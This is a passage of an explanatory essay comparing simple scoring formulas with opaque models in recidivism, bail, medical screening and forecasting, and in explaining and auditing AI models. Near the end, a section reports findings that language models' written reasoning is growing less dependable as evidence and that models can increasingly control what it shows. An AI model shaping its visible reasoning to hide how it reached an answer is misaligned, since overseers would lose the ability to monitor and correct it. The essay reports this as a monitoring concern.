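The comparison was unfair to the demographic regressions. They flagged only people whose predicted chance was above 50%, which is rare for an outcome that happens to 15% or 22% of people, while several teams tuned their cut-offs to raise their scores. Given the birth rates, the demographic regressions scored lower than flagging everyone would have, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they ranked people. The regression on stated plans used the same 50% cut-off, so the true gap between it and the boosted trees may be smaller than 0.12. The survey test set also had only 395 people, and the 95% confidence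 interval for the winner's score runs from 0.68 to 0.83.

To estimate the ceiling on predictive accuracy, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose births depended only on age, having a partner, wanting a child, and luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception. Even a model given those three facts would make some mistakes. The best real models were well below that ceiling, so this luck can't explain all their errors. But the simulated couples never broke up or changed their plans. Those events also depend partly on luck, so the true ceiling is probably lower, by an unknown amount.

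The best register model barely improved after its first 100,000 people, so more data of the same kind would not have helped much. Better questions did help. When Sivak and colleagues tested both winning models on the same people, the survey model had the lower error, even though the register model had learned from about 4,000 times as many cases. Survey models did substantially worse without the questions about wanting children. Courts can't easily copy this success, because defendants have a strong reason to promise good behavior, whereas people have little reason to lie to a survey about wanting a baby.

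PreFer modestly favors boosted trees over a regression on one question and provides no evidence in favor of the more elaborate networks. The contest ended in October 2024, before tabular foundation models rose to the top of the leaderboards.

### Predicting rearrest in Broward County

Predictions of reoffending are limited to a similar accuracy in practice, and many researchers have tested them on the same people. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts, gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents were ever in jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs.

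Journalists at ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with records of who was arrested again within two years. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used these records to show that a formula that added up only age and number of past convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. They also paid 400 people online, with little or no expertise in criminal justice, to read short descriptions of defendants and guess who would reoffend. These people were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a logistic regression on the facts in the descriptions reached 66.6%.

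Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, got about the same accuracy as COMPAS from three rules. Predict rearrest if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or
- anyone with more than three prior offenses.

In all other cases, the list predicts no rearrest. A reader can find faults in it within a minute. It predicts that a 20-year-old man with no record will be arrested again, and changes that prediction on his 21st birthday. It also treats men and women differently, which a court might forbid.

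The program that wrote the list builds candidate lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest error that any completed version could have, including a small penalty for each extra rule. If a complete list already does better, the program stops extending the unfinished one. It usually finds the best list in seconds and proves within about 10 minutes that no other list built from the same candidate rules would score better on the training data. An analyst can use it to check whether an accurate short list exists before buying an opaque model. On the Broward data, the best list was as accurate as a random forest. But the program treats wrongly predicted and missed arrests as equally bad, and Angelino and colleagues warn against using its lists directly as policy.

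COMPAS's owner, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which states that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions assess what help a person needs. If so, far fewer data-entry errors could affect the score than the length of the form suggests. The tie would also be less surprising, because COMPAS may itself be a fairly simple but secret model. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their two-variable formula on the same cases they used to fit it.

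Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, largely answer the suspicion about simple formulas in general. They fitted a logistic regression to 6,214 of the Broward defendants and tested it on the other 1,000, where it did at least as well as COMPAS. But they didn't test it in another county. A formula fitted in Broward has an advantage there over a tool sold across the country, so the company's demand for an outside test remains unmet.

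| Accuracy on the Broward data | Any rearrest (48% of people) | Rearrest for violence (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that nobody is rearrested | 52% | 89% |
| Lay people without feedback, Lin and colleagues | 62% | 60% |
| Lay people with feedback, Dressel and Farid | 62% | – |
| Lay people with feedback, Lin and colleagues | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Age and past convictions, Dressel and Farid | About the same as COMPAS | – |
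| Three rules, Angelino and colleagues | About the same as COMPAS | – |
| Logistic regression, Dressel and Farid | 67% | – |
| Logistic regression, Lin and colleagues | 68% | 89% |

With 1,000 test cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the ranking of the formulas is uncertain. The gap between the formulas and the top row matters more. The best formula was correct for about 16 more people in 100 than someone who always answered "no".

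### When people do worse than formulas

Dressel and Farid's lay people had unusually good conditions for making predictions. They saw only a few facts, most of them relevant, and learned after every guess whether it was right. About half of the defendants reoffended, so not knowing how common rearrest is would cause little error. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and changed these conditions one at a time.

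As the table shows, when violence was rare, people without feedback expected far too much of it, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how uncommon it was. Feedback corrected most of this, but judges seldom learn what became of the people they sentenced or released. The formulas were 89% accurate, but predicting that nobody would be violent did equally well. For rare outcomes, ranking people by risk is more informative than predicting yes or no for each person.

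Lin and colleagues therefore also compared rankings, using records of people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison. They added ten facts to each description, such as drinking problems and employment. The half of the group that human raters ranked riskiest contained 58% of those who went back to prison, barely more than the 50% expected from a random half. The figure was 74% for the Level of Service Inventory, a standard checklist, and 80% for a logistic regression. The extra facts improved the regression's rankings but hardly improved the human ones. So two variables are not always enough, though in this case a weighted sum could use the others.

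The participants were not judges, and the experiment left out distractions that real case files contain. Judges might know better what to look for, or a dramatic detail might mislead them more easily.

Opaque models have done better elsewhere. *Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour* reports an average AUC of 0.853 for boosted trees, well above the average of 0.74 for 12 machine-learning models of reoffending in an earlier review. The boosted trees also beat simple baselines, but these were much weaker than a good points score because each used only one fact, either the number of previous offenses or whether the young person had offended at all.

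### Bail, and the people whose outcomes nobody sees

In a bail decision, a judge chooses whether to let a defendant go home until trial or to demand money first, and those who can't pay wait in jail. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, studied 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large US city, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court. They fitted a logistic regression on age and past failures to appear, rescaled the weights so that the largest was 10, and rounded them:

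| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

If judges released everyone with fewer than 10.5 points, they would require bail from a 19-year-old who had missed court once (14 points) but release a 35-year-old who had missed it twice (10 points). They would also release everyone over 50, whatever their record.

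Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule would release 84% of defendants without bail, compared with the judges' 69%, while the share who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 64 inputs did almost exactly as well as the two-input table. The judges' main weakness seems to have been inconsistency. Some released more than 90% of defendants and others about half, although they saw similar people.

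These are estimates because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases 80 of them, and 8 fail to appear. An analyst may assume that 10% of the other 20 would also have failed to appear, which makes 10 failures if all 100 are released. But perhaps the judge jailed those 20 because they had talked about leaving the state, and half of them would have failed to appear. The total would then be 18, and the analyst could not tell from the records that 10 was wrong.

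Jung and colleagues used the real outcome wherever their rule agreed with the judge, and a prediction from another model wherever it didn't. Here is their own small illustration, with the value used for each person in the last column:

| Rule | Judge | What happened | Chance of failing to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Appeared | 0% |
| Bail | Bail | Failed to appear | 100% |
| Bail | Release | Failed to appear | 70% (predicted under bail) |
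| Release | Bail | Appeared | 30% (predicted if released) |
| Release | Release | Appeared | 0% |

The average, 40%, is the estimated failure rate under the rule.

The method works only if judges had no important information beyond the records, so Jung and colleagues checked how much a hidden fact could matter. If a hidden fact doubled the odds of release and doubled or halved the odds of failing to appear, the estimated failure rate typically changed by half a percentage point. With tripled odds, it changed by about one point. When they estimated the rate separately for each judge's cases, it was between 12% and 14%, including for judges who already agreed with the rule nearly 80% of the time. The finding therefore looks fairly robust, though no check can rule out a hidden fact with a stronger effect.

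The finding that the table and the forest perform equally well is a little less certain than the gain over judges. A logistic regression supplied the missing outcomes for jailed defendants, so the comparison would not reflect any patterns the forest found among them that a regression can't represent. Even a tiny difference would add up, since half a percentage point of 165,000 cases is about 800 missed court dates.

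The best-known argument for using an opaque model in bail decisions is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They applied boosted trees to New York City arrests and estimated that the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

One of their checks avoids filling in missing outcomes. Suppose lenient judges release 90 defendants in 100 and strict judges release 80, and chance largely decides which judge a defendant gets. The outcomes of the lenient judges' 90 are all known. The check removes the 10 whom the model rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. If fewer of the remaining 80 fail to appear in court than of the strict judges' 80, the model's selection was better than the strict judges'. This check can't test a policy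 that releases people whom even lenient judges would jail.

Gains of this size support mechanical prediction, but they support opaque models only if a simple rule would gain much less. Jung and colleagues point out that the boosted-tree study did not consider simple rules. Their two-input table roughly halved the number of people who had to pay bail. The two results aren't directly comparable, because some defendants pay bail and go home, but they suggest that most of the benefit may come from treating similar defendants alike.

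A model that outperforms judges on average also shouldn't necessarily replace every judge. In a later study, reported in Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The estimate doesn't show how many of the other judges a model could improve on.

### When nothing predicts well

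Simple and complex models tie most easily when neither can predict much, and a result from Jung and colleagues explains why. They treat a simple score as the complex model's score plus random noise. If the complex scores follow bell curves of equal width for people with and without the outcome, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{simple}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{complex}})}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right),$$

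where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each group. With γ at 0.5, simplifying lowers an AUC of 0.85 to 0.80, one of 0.65 to 0.62, and one of 0.55 to 0.54. The simplification is equally crude in all three cases, but where the complex model has little skill, there is little to lose.

The same team's results on 22 public datasets fit this pattern. Random forests averaged an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.87 for points scores with at most five inputs. Luck matters much less in several of those datasets, such as chess endgames and edible mushrooms, than in a person's next two years. The tie in Broward County is good evidence against paying for a secret model there, but it does little to show that three rules would be enough in a hospital.

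People have drawn opposite conclusions from the Broward tie. The company equivant said it confirmed that COMPAS predicts as well as other good methods. Angelino and colleagues saw it as a reason to question the need for a proprietary tool, and Dressel and Farid thought it cast doubt on predicting reoffending by algorithm at all. The accuracy figures are compatible with all three views, because whether 65% is good enough depends on what a court does with the prediction and what it would do without it.

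A judge at a bail hearing has to decide one way or the other, and judges left to decide without a formula disagree widely about similar defendants. Even a weak formula may help there, and a readable one lets the defendant contest the count of missed court dates. By contrast, a welfare agency deciding whether to investigate families that a model flags as likely to get into trouble could also do nothing, or offer help to everyone who asks. Salganik and colleagues advise officials to ask whether the achievable accuracy is adequate for the purpose, as well as whether a complex model improves on a simple one. For an outcome like eviction, where the best of 160 teams barely improved on predicting the average for everyone, the agency would have a strong reason to use neither kind of model.

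## Evidence from images, text and language models

Most of the evidence for simple models, including Rudin's claim that they lose little accuracy, concerns data already organized into meaningful columns. Mammograms and doctors' letters have no such columns, so without an opaque model to process them, a formula may have to rely on what a person has read and written down.

### Why a pixel has no sensible weight

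Anyone building a points score has to know which direction is bad for each predictor. A nurse knows this for breathing rate, but nobody can know it for a pixel. In an invented example, an image is a square of four pixels, exactly two of them bright. In diseased tissue the bright pixels are side by side or one above the other, and in healthy tissue they are at opposite corners, so any given pixel can be bright in either.

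| Tissue | Equally common pictures | How often any one pixel is bright |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Top, bottom, left or right pair bright | 2 times in 4 |
| Healthy | Either diagonal pair bright | 1 time in 2 |

Every pixel is bright half the time in both kinds of tissue. Any weighted sum of the four pixels therefore has the same average for diseased and healthy tissue, and its AUC is exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. Weighted sums failed in the same way on the matched grafts, where a clinician could fix the problem by adding one column. Here too, one column would be enough, recording whether the bright pixels share an edge. But a real mammogram has millions of pixels, and a tumor can appear anywhere in it, at any size and with many textures. Nobody has managed to write all the useful columns by hand.

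Models that score text by counting and weighting words have a similar problem. They assign the same total to a patient who "reports chest pain, denies smoking" and one who "denies chest pain, reports smoking", because the two notes contain the same words.

Some text tasks are easier than interpreting medical notes, where the meaning of a word like "pain" depends on the rest of the sentence. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tested several models on a well-known spam dataset whose columns are mostly the frequencies of particular words and characters. Logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.921 and boosted trees 0.957. Logistic regression can give a dollar sign a sensible weight because it points toward spam in most emails, whatever surrounds it.

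### What opaque models can do with raw inputs

A randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden provides the clearest measure of what people gain from an opaque model that reads images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, radiologists worked with an AI system that scored the images, and they gave the riskiest ones two readings and most of the rest one.

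In one trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown 44% fewer readings. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence of earlier detection than of any benefit to the women's later health.

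This trial is strong evidence for using opaque models. It assigned women to the AI at random, so doctors could judge the system by its results without inspecting its weights. No points score based on pixels could have competed with it. But the AI did not make the decision alone, because a radiologist looked at the same image and could disagree with it. A judge who receives only a risk score can't do that in the same way.

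Forecasting world events is another task where the data doesn't come in ready-made columns. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI programs and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

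The tie depends on which programs are on the team. A team of all 274 programs trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals each beat every program. Metaculus reports that the spring tournament was similar, with 173 programs and 297 scored questions. On a separate benchmark, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

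By Grove and Meehl's reasoning, a tie should go to the cheaper method, which here would be the programs. But these programs, unlike a formula, are not easy to check. An agency that used them could record how often their forecasts came true, but it would have no rule that an outsider could apply to a particular case. Forecasts of public events also get a clear answer within months, unlike many bail decisions.

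### Language models against simple medical scores

When the inputs are already a few numbers, skill at reading has much less to add. A common test for scarring of the liver, FIB-4, needs only the patient's age and three blood results:

$$\text{FIB-4} = \frac{\text{age} \times \text{AST}}{\text{platelets} \times \sqrt{\text{ALT}}}.$$

AST and ALT are liver enzymes. A patient of 53 with an AST of 55, an ALT of 78 and a platelet count of 202 scores 1.63, which is above the usual cut-off of 1.3, so a doctor would order further tests. (Taking logarithms turns the formula into a weighted sum.)

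Angelakis, De Vito and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis*, compared FIB-4 with GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. Biopsies had already shown which patients had advanced scarring. The researchers gave GPT-4o each patient's age, blood results and FIB-4 score, told it the cut-off, and asked for a yes-or-no classification. They also tested two other opaque models and a version of GPT-4o they had trained further on data from 486 Chinese patients. The test patients were 147 people in Malaysia and 97 in India.

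| Method | AUC, Malaysia | AUC, India |
|---|---|---|
| FIB-4 with a cut-off of 1.3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o with further training | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| TabPFN, a tabular foundation model | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Neural network with 354 weights | 0.77 | 0.67 |

These AUCs come from yes-or-no answers, so each is the average of the share of scarred patients the method flagged and the share of other patients it cleared. When Angelakis and colleagues used the full range of scores, FIB-4 had the highest AUC in Malaysia (0.85, against 0.81 for TabPFN and 0.83 for the small network) and the lowest in India (0.63, against 0.69 and 0.70). GPT-4o gave only yes-or-no answers, so it has no comparable figure. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for FIB-4's yes-or-no AUC in Malaysia (0.66 to 0.83) includes the table's result for every other method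 there.

Without further training, GPT-4o did slightly worse than the formula, which it could have matched just by checking whether one number in its instructions was larger than another. Its answers also varied a little over five runs on the same patients, even though the researchers used the setting that reduces such variation. An outsider who reran a case might therefore get a different answer from the one the patient got. Newer language models may well do better, but they will still be limited by the information in the blood tests.

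A language model did better in a test on intensive care patients. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) adapts a language model to predict how long patients will survive, and scores it by the C-index, a version of the AUC for the timing of events. The language model reached 0.776, compared with 0.746 for SAPS-II, an established points score, and 0.753 for Cox regression, the usual weighted sum for survival times. A neural network built on Cox regression reached 0.770. The language model's lead over the points score is about as large as many of the gaps on ordinary tabular data, but the neural network achieved most of that lead without a language model.

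### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

Giving up the opaque model for mammograms would therefore have a real drawback. People usually propose keeping the model and adding a post-hoc explanation. SHAP divides each prediction among the inputs, so an applicant might learn that low income raised the predicted risk by 12 points and a long job history lowered it by 5. LIME makes many small changes to one person's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. For images, a saliency map highlights the pixels that affected the output most.

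Rudin objects that such an explanation can misstate the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model may describe a different calculation. Suppose a court's model uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A second model could reproduce its predictions fairly well from race, and a defendant might then be told "high risk because you are Black" even though the court's model never used race. Rudin argues that ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it inferred from a fitted model that COMPAS depended on race.

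Saliency maps also show only which parts of an image a network used, not how it used them. In Rudin's example, the map that supposedly explains why a picture is labeled "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for the label "flute". Researchers who print only the map for the correct label hide this similarity.

Explanation methods can be checked for accuracy on a readable model, because its most important inputs are known exactly. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) does this with a readable model of heart disease. LIME put about 81% of pairs of inputs in the right order of importance, and its list of the ten most important inputs contained only about six of the true ten. A general version of SHAP ordered about 94% of pairs correctly, but needed 500 samples. Even for a readable model, the explanations were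 estimates, and their quality depended heavily on the method.

The best recent reply to Rudin comes from Selbæk and Hammer, who turned explanations back into predictors. They plotted each input's SHAP contribution against its value, averaged the points into a curve, and added the curves together. Apart from setting the overall level, they fitted nothing, so the new predictor could know only what the explanation contained. They then tested it on new cases from datasets with yes-or-no outcomes:

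| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Plain weighted sum | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the evidence leans against Rudin's position, because an institution can keep the opaque model, which scores 0.917, and show people explanations that contain nearly as much predictive information as the additive model. They add that a number like this doesn't establish whether people can contest a decision.

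The result is good evidence against the claim that explanations are empty, but weaker evidence against the claim that they can mislead. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP accounted for 80% of the variation in the opaque models' predictions, and the one rebuilt from LIME for only 54%. Most of what they missed was interactions between features. If the model with an AUC of 0.917 refused an applicant because of an interaction, the explanation would leave that interaction out. The additive model's AUC would be 0.017 lower, but the curves the institution showed the applicant would be the ones it had used to make the decision.

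An applicant also can't verify a SHAP explanation by checking that its contributions sum to the difference between their prediction and the average prediction, because fabricated contributions can have the same sum. Even specialists have trouble checking explanations. Selbæk and Hammer tested five established measures of explanation quality and found that two usually scored an explanation with added noise above the intact one, and a third scored one with shuffled values above it. They also found that a standard LIME program stores its results under two labels, with opposite signs. An analyst who reads the more obvious label would report every factor's effect in the wrong direction.

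Counterfactual explanations are easier to check. They describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as 300 more in monthly income, and anyone with access to the model can rerun it with that change to confirm this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes these explanations as the closest to what a rejected applicant can use, but also as the most useful to someone who wants to game the model. They show an applicant how to get a different decision, but not whether the model's rule is sensible.

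### Letting an opaque model read and a formula decide

A different approach confines the opaque part to reading. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first converts the raw input into concepts that people have named, and a second function predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the design as

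$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y,$$

where x is the input, c the list of concepts and y the prediction. In the original version, ψ is a weighted sum. For an x-ray of a knee, φ might estimate the size of any bone spurs and the width of the joint, and ψ would weight these to grade the arthritis. This is the division of labor that worked when doctors coded biopsies for a formula, with a network in place of the doctors. It needs training images on which people have labeled every concept, which is expensive.

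A language model can often read text without being trained on a new set of labels. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), the emergency physician Vera Zúñiga had a language model extract facts from patients' notes and used ordinary code to calculate scores from them. One was the HEART score, which gives patients with chest pain 0 to 2 points for each of five items. A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 or more high.

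Here is an invented case. A man of 58 has moderately suspicious chest pain and a normal heart tracing (ECG). He smokes. The note rules out the score's other risk factors except diabetes and high blood pressure, which it doesn't mention, and it gives no result for troponin, a blood test for heart damage. The language model has to mark each fact as present, absent or unknown:

| Item | What the language model extracts | Points |
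|---|---|---|
| History | Moderately suspicious | 1 |
| ECG | Normal | 0 |
| Age | 58 | 1 |
| Risk factors | Smoking present, diabetes and high blood pressure unknown | 1 or 2 |
| Troponin | Unknown | 0 to 2 |
| **Total** | | **3 to 6** |

The possible totals cover both low and moderate risk, so the code prompts the doctor for the troponin result. It is normal, which narrows the total to 3 or 4. The code then prompts for diabetes and high blood pressure. The man has both, and three risk factors add 2 points, so his total is 4, which is moderate risk. If the code had treated missing facts as normal, he would have scored 3 and been classed as low risk. Anyone with the five extracted items and the scorecard can repeat the calculation.

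But suppose the language model had marked diabetes as absent instead of unknown. Even if the patient had high blood pressure, the number of risk factors would then reach only two, which still earns 1 point. With a normal troponin, the total would be 3, and the code would not request more information. The patient would be in the wrong category, but an auditor who checked only the formula would find nothing wrong because the arithmetic would be correct. To find the error, the auditor would have to go back to the note, where the medication list might have included metformin, a diabetes drug.

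Vera Zúñiga tested the design on 1,200 artificial emergency cases, using six scores and a simulated doctor who answered questions:

| Method | Correct category | Patients placed too low | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model reads, code asks only what could matter | 99.4% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| The same, but missing facts count as normal | 91.2% | 8.5% | 0.21 |
| Large language model manages the whole task | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.99 |

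Under these conditions, letting open code make the decision barely reduced accuracy. On a subset of notes rewritten with typing errors and abbreviations, the small model and code together were right 98.6% of the time, and the large model 99.8%. When the simulated doctor sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the small model and code did better, with 87.0% right against 83.5% for the large model. In that test, the large model answered before it had enough facts to determine the answer in 2.7% of cases, which the code never did.

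The absolute figures probably overstate performance, because the language model that wrote the notes came from the same family as the small model that read them. A small comparison suggested that using related models improved the results by about 3 percentage points.

As a check on the reading, the language model must support every fact with a quotation, and the code rejects any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the note. This catches invented evidence but not misunderstanding. The model could quote "diabetes" from a note that says "father has diabetes" and wrongly record that the patient has it. Even with the check, about twice in every 100 notes, the small model marked a fact as absent when the note hadn't mentioned it.

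Real notes were harder to score. In 584 published case reports, the recorded facts settled the risk category only 52% of the time, and only 13% of the time for HEART. In 5% to 7% of the reports, the correct score fell outside the range the code had calculated, because the language model had extracted something incorrectly. Most of these errors involved HEART. This is unsurprising, because although the formula is completely open, one of its inputs depends on the language model's opaque judgment of whether pain is "moderately suspicious".

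A hospital can at least measure this error by having staff fill in the card themselves for a sample of notes and comparing the results item by item. The comparison would show whether the language model was misreading troponin results or medical histories. A single opaque risk score has no separate items to check in this way. Analysts can also use extracted facts to build a new score. For example, *Pre-AF 13* (2026) presents a readable risk score, mined from discharge reports, for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

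Concept bottleneck models have another weakness when all their parts are trained together. The network passes on each concept as a number, such as 0.61 for moderate bone spurs, and training adjusts that number in whatever way improves the final prediction. The later decimals may come to encode information about the image unrelated to bone spurs. Rounding each concept to a few whole points, as medical scores do, leaves much less room for this.

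### Networks built to be readable

Some researchers try to make the network itself easier to understand. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built a network that compares patches of a new photograph with patches from its training photographs and adds up the similarities. It might identify a bird because the head resembles one stored patch and the wing another, and a person can look at both pairs. On photographs of 200 bird species, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network it was based on. People can follow the final sum but not how the network computes each similarity, and two patches it treats as alike may look different to them.

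The same idea works on tables. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last step of a tabular foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. If the three past borrowers most similar to a loan applicant have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted, the predicted risk is 70%. Accuracy on 55 datasets was on par with existing foundation models. A loan officer can look at the three borrowers and object that one is nothing like the applicant, but the applicant usually can't, because the records are private. Nobody can tell from the model why it rated those borrowers as similar to the applicant.

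Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, also use a foundation model to find similar cases, but then fit a weighted sum to make the prediction. Over 386 tests, this was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model alone, and it beat a strong boosted-tree program in 266. The weights show exactly how each person's prediction was calculated, but not why the model chose the cases behind them. Because the weights change from person to person, the same income may count differently for two applicants, so a court or lender that has to publish one rule for everyone couldn't use this method.

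Elhadri and colleagues rebuilt a neural network so that its output is a weighted sum of learned features. Anyone can check this final step by adding up the terms, and a second program describes each feature in words. The network's F1 score averaged 0.81 across their seven datasets, slightly below boosted trees at 0.83 but above a decision tree at 0.76 and logistic regression at 0.58. Logistic regression did badly mainly on three datasets with more than two possible outcomes.

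The descriptions are less reliable than the sum. In data on people's incomes, one feature is described as "unmarried, aged 22 or under, working 32 hours a week or less". That fits only 38% of the people for whom the feature is strongly active, and the rest have something else in common that the description omits. There are also many features to read. A typical credit decision involved 19, and the average in a forest cover dataset was 115. The descriptions come from a post-hoc method, so Rudin's objection applies to them too.

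Language models are much larger, and work on making them readable is at an earlier stage. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights and a layer of named concepts just before its output. In simplified form, the score for each possible next word is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i c_i\,v_i + \text{remainder},$$

where $c_i$ measures how active concept i is and $v_i$ how strongly that concept favors the word. The developers used an automated process to draw up more than 33,000 concepts and label the training text with them. Because the concepts feed directly into the output, someone can turn one down and see the text change, which is a stronger test than reading a description.

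By the developers' own figures, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. In their experiments on smaller models, the penalty from adding the concept layer stayed roughly constant as models grew. This is encouraging, but models the size of Steerling-8B are far weaker than the best language models. An auditor also couldn't check 33,000 concepts one by one, and the remainder has no names. The ordinary network that sets how active each concept is remains opaque.

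A more radical method sets nearly all of a language model's connections to zero during training, so that each part connects to only a few others. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used this method to trace the complete calculation for simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a piece of text in computer code. Their models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Researchers also trace parts of ordinary language models after training, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls that work immature and not yet a way to show compliance with rules.

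### A language model's written reasoning

The easiest way to inspect a language model is to read what it writes. Many models work through a hard question in text before answering, which often improves the answer, so an institution can keep the text without losing accuracy. If the text about the man with chest pain included "no diabetes mentioned, so count it as absent", a doctor reading it would spot the mistake at once.

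If a lender's model wrote 500 words on each of 10,000 applications, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 330 hours to read it all. The lender could have staff read a sample, or it could use a second model to search the text for problems, but then somebody would have to check the second model.

The more serious weakness is that a language model's written reasoning may not describe how the model produced its answer. Madsen and colleagues point out that the stated reason can be plausible and still have no connection with the actual calculation. Deleting a sentence from the reasoning may not change the answer, whereas changing a number on a points scorecard changes the total that determines the decision. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence of how models reach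 their answers. As models improve, they solve more hard problems without it and can better control what it shows. A mistake in the text is worth investigating, but an auditor who finds none still doesn't know what produced the answer.

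## Experiments and trials with people who use the models

The case for simple models assumes that people who can see how a model works will understand it, follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested these assumptions with doctors, judges and paid volunteers. People understand short formulas better, but the main experiments on whether they also use them better found no improvement.

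### Predicting apartment prices with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighborhood, most of them with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and distance from the subway, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted price. The researchers changed only how they presented the model. Some people got a model with two inputs (number of bathrooms and square footage), and others got one with all eight. Some could see the weights, and the rest saw a black box. Both models were weighted sums that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and they were about equally accurate.

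The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practiced on ten apartments, learning what each had sold for. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of these were ordinary, but the last two had one bedroom and two or three bathrooms. The model priced those two far too high because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

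People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-input black box. They would have done better to follow it completely, because the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted it. (People with any of the models still did much better than a comparison group with none.)

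Seeing the model's weights did harm on the three-bathroom apartment, where people who could see them stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people with a black box did. The results for the two-bathroom apartment were less consistent, perhaps because it was less unusual, but people with no model estimated its price most accurately.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Did people who saw the weights correct large errors less? |
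|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
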